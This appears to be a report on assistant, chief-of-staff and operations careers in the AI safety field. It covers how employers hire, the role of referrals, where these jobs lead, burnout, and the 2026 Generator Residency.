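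Mac Aulay's own career is a good example of how outside experience can help. As a teenager she reorganized failing fast-food shops, and by her own account saved about two-thirds of them. She later worked at a hospital, where she calculated that her changes had saved $8 million, and at the consulting firm Deloitte. But before running operations at the Centre, she worked at the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit with close ties to the community, where she could have picked up much of the context she later thought essential.

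Chief-of-staff roles differ in how much knowledge of the field they require from the start. Someone who had opened an office and hired staff at a startup could probably make quick progress in GovAI's Washington role, although choosing a head of US policy would require more knowledge of the field. At the Center for AI Safety, management experience would help the President's chief of staff mediate between executives, but the decisions they make on his behalf could depend on views about AI that an outsider hasn't yet learned.

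### Which experience transfers best

The employer with the most direct hiring experience among those interviewed in 2026 thought nonprofit experience was the best sign of a good operations hire. Nonprofits have legal obligations, funding cycles and working rhythms that commercial companies don't share. This is one person's view, but it suggests that a manager from a medium-sized charity might be a safer choice than a consultant with a more prestigious CV.

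Employers may treat startup experience partly as a sign that someone can act quickly with little information. If so, those who insist on it will miss people who learned to do this elsewhere. Someone with more than 20 years in public health said several people had told them that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety work. This person replied that public health workers often have to tackle new problems without enough information or resources.

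A good résumé is also an imperfect guide to performance. One organization found that candidates with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well by setting priorities, being thorough and showing independent judgment. The employers interviewed came closest to agreeing on practical work tests as a way to assess operations candidates. These tests let outsiders demonstrate their skill directly if the tasks resemble the job. One candidate reported a test of different skills from those in the job description.

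Hiring only insiders also causes problems. One employer described operations teams run by people with no operations background, who needed extra training and whose work needed correction. Another said researchers had become managers out of duty rather than because the job suited them. A startup manager could well do better in these jobs, even after a slow start.

80,000 Hours notes that someone with both management experience and a strong understanding of AI safety may be well suited to founding an organization. For them, a chief-of-staff job would be the better choice only if it were more valuable than what they could build themselves.

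### Years of experience

It isn't clear that a chief of staff needs to be senior. Barnes concluded from the 2025 survey that people "don't need 10+ years or a niche skill set" to contribute. However, Barnes was encouraging job hunters in general, and the same survey found that great chiefs of staff were hard to find.

Coefficient Giving opened both of its May 2026 chief-of-staff posts, in AI governance and biosecurity, to people "from early-career to very senior", and said it would shape each role around the person hired. It still wanted applicants to be familiar with catastrophic risks. The advertisement doesn't show whom it hired.

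One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could clearly stand in for the organization's leaders on strategic questions, such as designing a budget on the assumption that very powerful AI will arrive soon. 80,000 Hours adds that many organizations train and promote junior staff into senior posts because they can't find experienced people who understand their thinking. Some of these organizations may therefore still value experience and promote junior staff only as a second choice.

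In late 2019 and early 2020, 80,000 Hours ran two hiring rounds for its internal systems team that focused on people who had been office managers or personal assistants. Neither led to a hire. It concluded that it should have given less weight to prior experience and looked for unusually capable people strongly aligned with its mission. It changed its process and made a hire in September 2020. A single hire doesn't prove that the new criteria were better, and the earlier rounds had asked for assistant experience rather than a record of building organizations.

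The employers interviewed in 2026 mostly thought the field had enough motivated junior generalists and too few senior ones. This fits the other evidence if years of experience are only a rough guide to what employers want. Three years helping a startup grow from 10 to 60 people may be better preparation than 15 years advising large companies.

### Hiring by referral

Employers often avoid the problem of judging outsiders by hiring people they already know. In the 2026 interviews, four participants said they most often hired through personal connections for operations and other generalist jobs, and all but one of the others implied the same.

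MATS Research found the same pattern in 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Employers learned far more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague's strong praise, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. MATS Research's explanation is that organizations with few people available to supervise can't risk hiring mistakes. The interviews were mostly about technical jobs, but this reasoning seems at least as relevant to a chief of staff, who may read the principal's email and speak in the principal's name.

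Consultants and startup managers are at a disadvantage when applying for these roles. 80,000 Hours describes a "chicken and egg" problem in which recruiters want evidence of good strategic decisions about AI safety, but people outside the field have few chances to make any. A manager's best work may also be known only to the people who were there, unlike a researcher's published papers. Experienced people also tend to have less time for the courses and conferences where they might meet someone willing to recommend them.

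The two interviewers later spoke to 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter AI safety. Thirteen of them, with an average of 15 years in fields such as technology, law, operations and consulting, called it the most complicated career change they had attempted. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Another, with about 15 years' experience in digital products, met organizations that couldn't see how to use those skills. Most interviewees came forward after the pair published an article about the problem, so the sample probably overrepresents frustrated applicants. The pair also didn't separate those who had found jobs from those still looking.

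Referrals may help explain why employers disagree about the shortage. The leader of one small, established research organization said hiring operations staff was not a major problem, because a referral had filled the last difficult vacancy. A well-connected leader who hires this way might never notice a shortage, and might never interview a capable consultant who lacks contacts.

Contract work offers a way around this. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that it was an underused, low-risk option for both sides, although the contracts can be hard to find at first. A consultant could, for example, spend a few weeks redesigning an organization's hiring process. The organization would see the quality of the consultant's work, and the consultant would learn how its leaders think and gain a possible reference.

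## Are these jobs a way into the field or a dead end?

Some people who assisted well-known thinkers in effective altruism later held influential jobs. Tanya Singh rose from Bostrom's executive assistant to director of strategy and operations at the Future of Humanity Institute. In 2020, van der Merwe named her and eight others who had done this kind of work for Bostrom, Ord or Will MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism. One of them, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, later led biosecurity grantmaking at Open Philanthropy. Joe Carlsmith became a researcher there and wrote a widely read report on the risk that AI systems will seek power. Luisa Rodriguez is now one of three hosts of 80,000 Hours' podcast.

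Van der Merwe's list includes both research assistants and personal assistants. Carlsmith, Rodriguez and van der Merwe himself all helped with research, so their careers are weak evidence about where administrative assistant jobs lead. Singh is the clearest example of an executive assistant who moved up, though she was already helping to manage the institute while she worked for Bostrom.

The list is also selective. Everyone on it worked for one of three famous Oxford philosophers, and an assistant who quit after a year and left the field is less likely to come to mind. No organization seems to have published what became of a full cohort of former assistants. The people who got these jobs were probably promising already, and some would have done well without them. A fairer test would compare them with the runners-up for the same jobs.

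### Research assistants

Van der Merwe took the job with Ord for its impact and hadn't foreseen how much it would help him as a researcher. He had less chance to choose his own projects or publish papers, but he thought working so closely with a top researcher had sped up his development by a few years compared with independent research. He then became a research assistant to Bostrom.

The estimate is hard to check because he was comparing his own progress with a path he never took. He had been planning to join the institute's Research Scholars Program, so he probably would have entered the field without Ord, though the job may have made him a better researcher sooner. Someone who wants an academic post should give the missing papers more weight than he did.

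Van der Merwe had one reservation about his career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that help someone get later jobs. He thought people in effective altruism regarded these jobs fairly highly, but that the jobs "can sound a bit baffling to anyone else." This matters more to someone who might want to leave the field, or who doubts that AI safety funding will last, than to someone who stays. Van der Merwe had already spent two years in finance, which outsiders would recognize on his résumé, but a new graduate who goes straight into one of these jobs might not have any experience they would recognize.

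### Personal and executive assistants

Another researcher's assistant said the work had moved over time from scheduling and email toward managing projects. This is probably the most common way to advance, but it requires a principal who has projects to hand over and is willing to do so. Many assistant jobs also have too few hours for this. Over four months around the start of 2022, more than 90 people in effective altruism sought help finding an assistant, mostly for about five hours a week. An assistant with four such clients would see how four people work but might never manage a project.

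Assistants are more likely to move into operations, as Singh did, or into a chief-of-staff post than to take over their boss's job. 80,000 Hours is optimistic about junior operations staff, and quotes Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who said that great ones can often "eat their boss's job." An operations associate usually works for an operations manager and can take over the manager's duties a few at a time. An assistant may work for a philosopher or a chief executive, and sorting that person's email does little to prepare the assistant for either job.

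Whether that step exists depends a lot on how fast the organization is growing. 80,000 Hours thinks people who perform well can advance quickly because the field is expanding, and it knows of one AI safety nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. An organization growing that fast has to create senior posts, and may promote junior staff into them. At an organization that stays at 12 people, an assistant may have to wait for someone to leave before being promoted.

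The tasks matter too, more than they did when Singh was an assistant. AI agents can now do much of the routine work, so two years spent mostly on calendars may not impress a future employer. Experience running hiring rounds and handling difficult colleagues should remain more valuable.

People considering assistant roles also have other non-research options. One technical researcher almost turned down a job co-directing the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, which supports people entering the field, but moved abroad to take it in 2024. A year later, this person was managing the hiring, team, programs and events of a multimillion-dollar research organization, and judged the move at least ten times as good as the alternative. This is only one person's account of their own success, but someone who can get a job running a small program should probably think hard before choosing to assist the head of a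 larger one.

### Chiefs of staff

Coefficient Giving told applicants in its 2025 hiring round that an exceptional hire could go on to oversee a new area of grantmaking, manage staff, or start and lead a new funding area. It described the chief-of-staff post for its whole catastrophic risks division as "an excellent platform" for people who want to grow in leadership and strategy. These claims come from recruitment material, and the advertisement includes no examples of earlier chiefs of staff who advanced this way.

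Even so, chiefs of staff seem much less likely to get stuck than junior assistants. Many were managers before and could be managers again. Their work, such as drafting a growth strategy or supervising staff, is also closer than an assistant's to what a head of operations or a program director does.

Chiefs of staff may struggle to prove what they did, since few people outside the organization see their work. For example, one who persuaded the principal to drop a bad project can't easily put that on a résumé, and the details may be confidential.

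### Recognition, isolation and burnout

Few people have written publicly about feeling stuck as an assistant in AI safety. Most of the complaints come from operations staff, who do similar work in some ways but usually for a whole team.

*Some problems in operations at EA orgs* reports on a session in which operations staff named a lack of respect as one of their four main problems. Some said they weren't invited to retreats, and others said they got recognition only when something went wrong. People complained three times about having to do work they were overqualified for. One group wrote "(Sometimes) Dead-end" and asked what was above them. The session was meant to collect problems, so it can't show how common they are, and "dead-end" was among the less frequent complaints.

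Pineapple Operations (2022) collected several first-hand accounts in a guide to operations work that leaves out assistant jobs. Vaidehi Agarwalla expected to be a good operations manager for several years, but lost motivation after the initial learning curve, especially on repetitive tasks. She also found the work isolating. She moved to a product job and thought her performance went "from a B to an A." Someone else described a job in which everything was an emergency and staff couldn't question orders, even when a task took hours and had no real purpose. That person eventually raised the problem with the organization's leaders, who took it well. The person wished they had spoken up sooner.

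Cristina Schmidt Ibáñez said contract and temporary work had helped her build the skills and credibility to get later jobs, but that she had burned out more than once from doing so much at once. Amrit Sidhu-Brar, by contrast, worked about 40 hours a week in operations, took five weeks off a year and had supportive managers. These sources also overlap, because Agarwalla co-wrote the summary of the operations session and contributed to Morgan's guide for assistants.

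Assistants have the additional problem of depending on one person. Morgan notes that an assistant relies solely on the principal for recognition, and thinks that serving someone in a community so focused on maximizing its impact risks burnout. She advises principals to give positive feedback and check that the assistant isn't overwhelmed.

An assistant also depends on the principal when looking for their next job. Employers in AI safety rely heavily on referrals, so the principal's recommendation may be the most valuable thing an assistant takes from the role, and a strong one from a respected researcher could help more than a credential. But an assistant who falls out with the principal, or whose principal loses influence, may have nobody else who can vouch for two years of work.

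Some people don't mind the low status. One former assistant compared operations staff to the crew of a play, who never get the glory of the cast, and said this was sometimes a relief. Someone else argued that people who care little about status have an advantage, because they can take very valuable assistant jobs that others overlook. On this view, some founders of mediocre organizations would do more good by assisting the best people in the field. That might be true of their impact, but it doesn't help with the career problem, because people who undervalue the job will probably undervalue it on a résumé too.

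### The missing career ladder

An aspiring researcher can progress from an introductory course to a technical bootcamp, a part-time research program and a full-time fellowship, then apply for junior research jobs with something to show from each. Kairos and Constellation, the two nonprofits behind the training program for generalists that opened in 2026, argue that generalists have nothing comparable. Generalists usually try to enter the field by running a strong university group and hoping that an organization hires them. Beginners therefore face the same "chicken and egg" problem as experienced outsiders.

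Kairos and Constellation count about 20 research fellowships that will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and seven programs for other kinds of work that will train about 300. Those seven cover fields including journalism, policy, communications and founding organizations, and none is for assistants. The two organizations also say that generalists could once prove themselves by starting their own projects, but that this has become harder as the field has filled up with established organizations.

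An assistant job partly solves this problem, since it gives an untested person a track record with someone whose opinion counts. But it doesn't provide a next step. Abraham Rowe, who ran operations at the research organization Rethink Priorities, observed that organizations sometimes struggle to offer ambitious staff any senior role outside people management. A participant in the new program, who interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety, reported that people who do become managers typically receive no training.

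### The Generator Residency

Kairos and Constellation ran the Generator Residency in Berkeley from mid-June to late August 2026. It paid residents $6,000 a month, plus housing and travel. Residents spent the first few weeks pitching projects and meeting people in the field, then carried out a project with a budget and a mentor. Some could continue for another three months. About 1,500 people applied and 27 took part.

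*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, the program's August 2026 account of its first cohort, reports that two of the 27 spent the summer as chiefs of staff. One of them, Matt Handzel, worked for Jeff Alstott, who was starting a new organization. Handzel spent most of his time on recruiting, which included writing job descriptions, setting up the hiring system and contacting possible candidates. He considered this the best way to learn how to found and expand an organization.

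Eliana Du worked for Nicole Ross, who leads the Constellation team that hosts events and visitors. Du helped with emails and a search for a chief executive, and made a worksheet for people joining AI companies. She wrote that she had learned how to get more done and now understood the field better. She had chosen Ross partly for the advice Ross gave in a talk, and valued how invested Ross was in her growth.

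Both wrote during the residency, for an account meant to promote it, before they could know what it would lead to. But the residency has clear advantages for a beginner. It is short and paid, and residents meet dozens of other people who might later recommend them, so they depend less on the principal.

Most other residents ran events, advised university groups or built tools. One was building a directory where organizations can share information, with consent, about people who have applied to their jobs and programs. If employers use it, an organization hiring a chief of staff could find a strong runner-up from another organization's search. That would address the credential problem more directly than another fellowship would.

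The organizers hope that most residents who want a job will be working full-time at an impactful organization within 12 months of the program's end, by late August 2027. They don't appear to have published any placement figures yet. The clearest results so far are new programs. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists two that came out of the residency: a paid fellowship for senior security professionals and a course for technical people moving into policy. In September 2026, Kairos was advertising for someone to lead and expand the residency.

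Constellation reports that more than 80% of the first cohort of its *Astra Fellowship*, which is mainly for researchers, now work full-time in AI safety. This is a possible benchmark for the Generator Residency. A similar figure would be encouraging, but admissions are so selective that many residents might have found jobs without the program. The organizers could learn more by also following up with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

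Other organizations are also opening routes into the field. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, and Larkin lists a GovAI fellowship in London for summer 2027 that takes people in operations and program management. Neither is specifically for assistants.

### When the principal needs someone to stay

An assistant who wants a more senior role may leave before their work makes up for the time spent training them, so Morgan advises raising this conflict before agreeing to work together. If the assistant gives an honest estimate of how long they will stay, both sides can plan the work to fit. Someone who may leave after six months shouldn't spend the first three learning the job, but could take on separate tasks that are useful from the start, such as planning a conference trip or clearing a backlog of paperwork. Someone who expects to stay three years has time to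 spend months learning how the principal makes decisions.

Coefficient Giving advertised a post supporting Alex Lawsen that was open to people earlier in their careers. It wanted someone who would be happy to stay in a supporting role for at least a couple of years, but it also promised that exceptional hires could advance. Both can be true if advancement comes later, but an ambitious applicant should ask about the timing.

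The operations staff in the 2022 session suggested reducing high turnover by hiring people "with less option value", meaning fewer attractive alternatives. This might well keep the post filled, but an employer who chooses assistants partly because they are unlikely to move on has little reason to help them advance.

Candidates have an incentive to exaggerate how long they will stay, since a principal may prefer someone who promises five years. But an assistant who promises five years and leaves after one risks losing the principal's recommendation, which may have been the main career benefit of the job. The conflict between them is milder when the assistant is promoted within the same organization, as Singh was.

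### How to test fit

Morgan recommends a trial, usually paid, in which the two people work together for a couple of weeks or the principal delegates a few specific tasks. She also suggests discussing what irritates each person at work, how they like to receive feedback, what the assistant isn't willing to do and their broad career goals. If the answers suggest a poor fit, it is much better to find out before anyone has quit another job.

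Repeated trials are less useful. Pineapple Operations points out that an employer who offers someone a project usually already considers them competent, so a second or third project may do little to improve their chances of a permanent job. Some contractors in the operations session said they always felt as if they were on a work trial. A candidate should ask at the start when the employer will decide.

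The best information about where a job leads probably comes from the people who had it before. A candidate could ask the principal, and then a former assistant in private:

- How long did the last two people stay, and what did they do next?
- How much of a normal week went on email, scheduling and errands?
- Which projects did they run, and which decisions could they make without asking?
- Who besides the principal saw their work well enough to recommend them?
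- What would happen to the job if the principal left?

It is worth asking a former assistant, if there is one, how the job felt after six months. Agarwalla lost interest only after she had learned the work, which a two-week trial would not have shown. If the post is new, colleagues who report to the principal can at least describe how well that person delegates.
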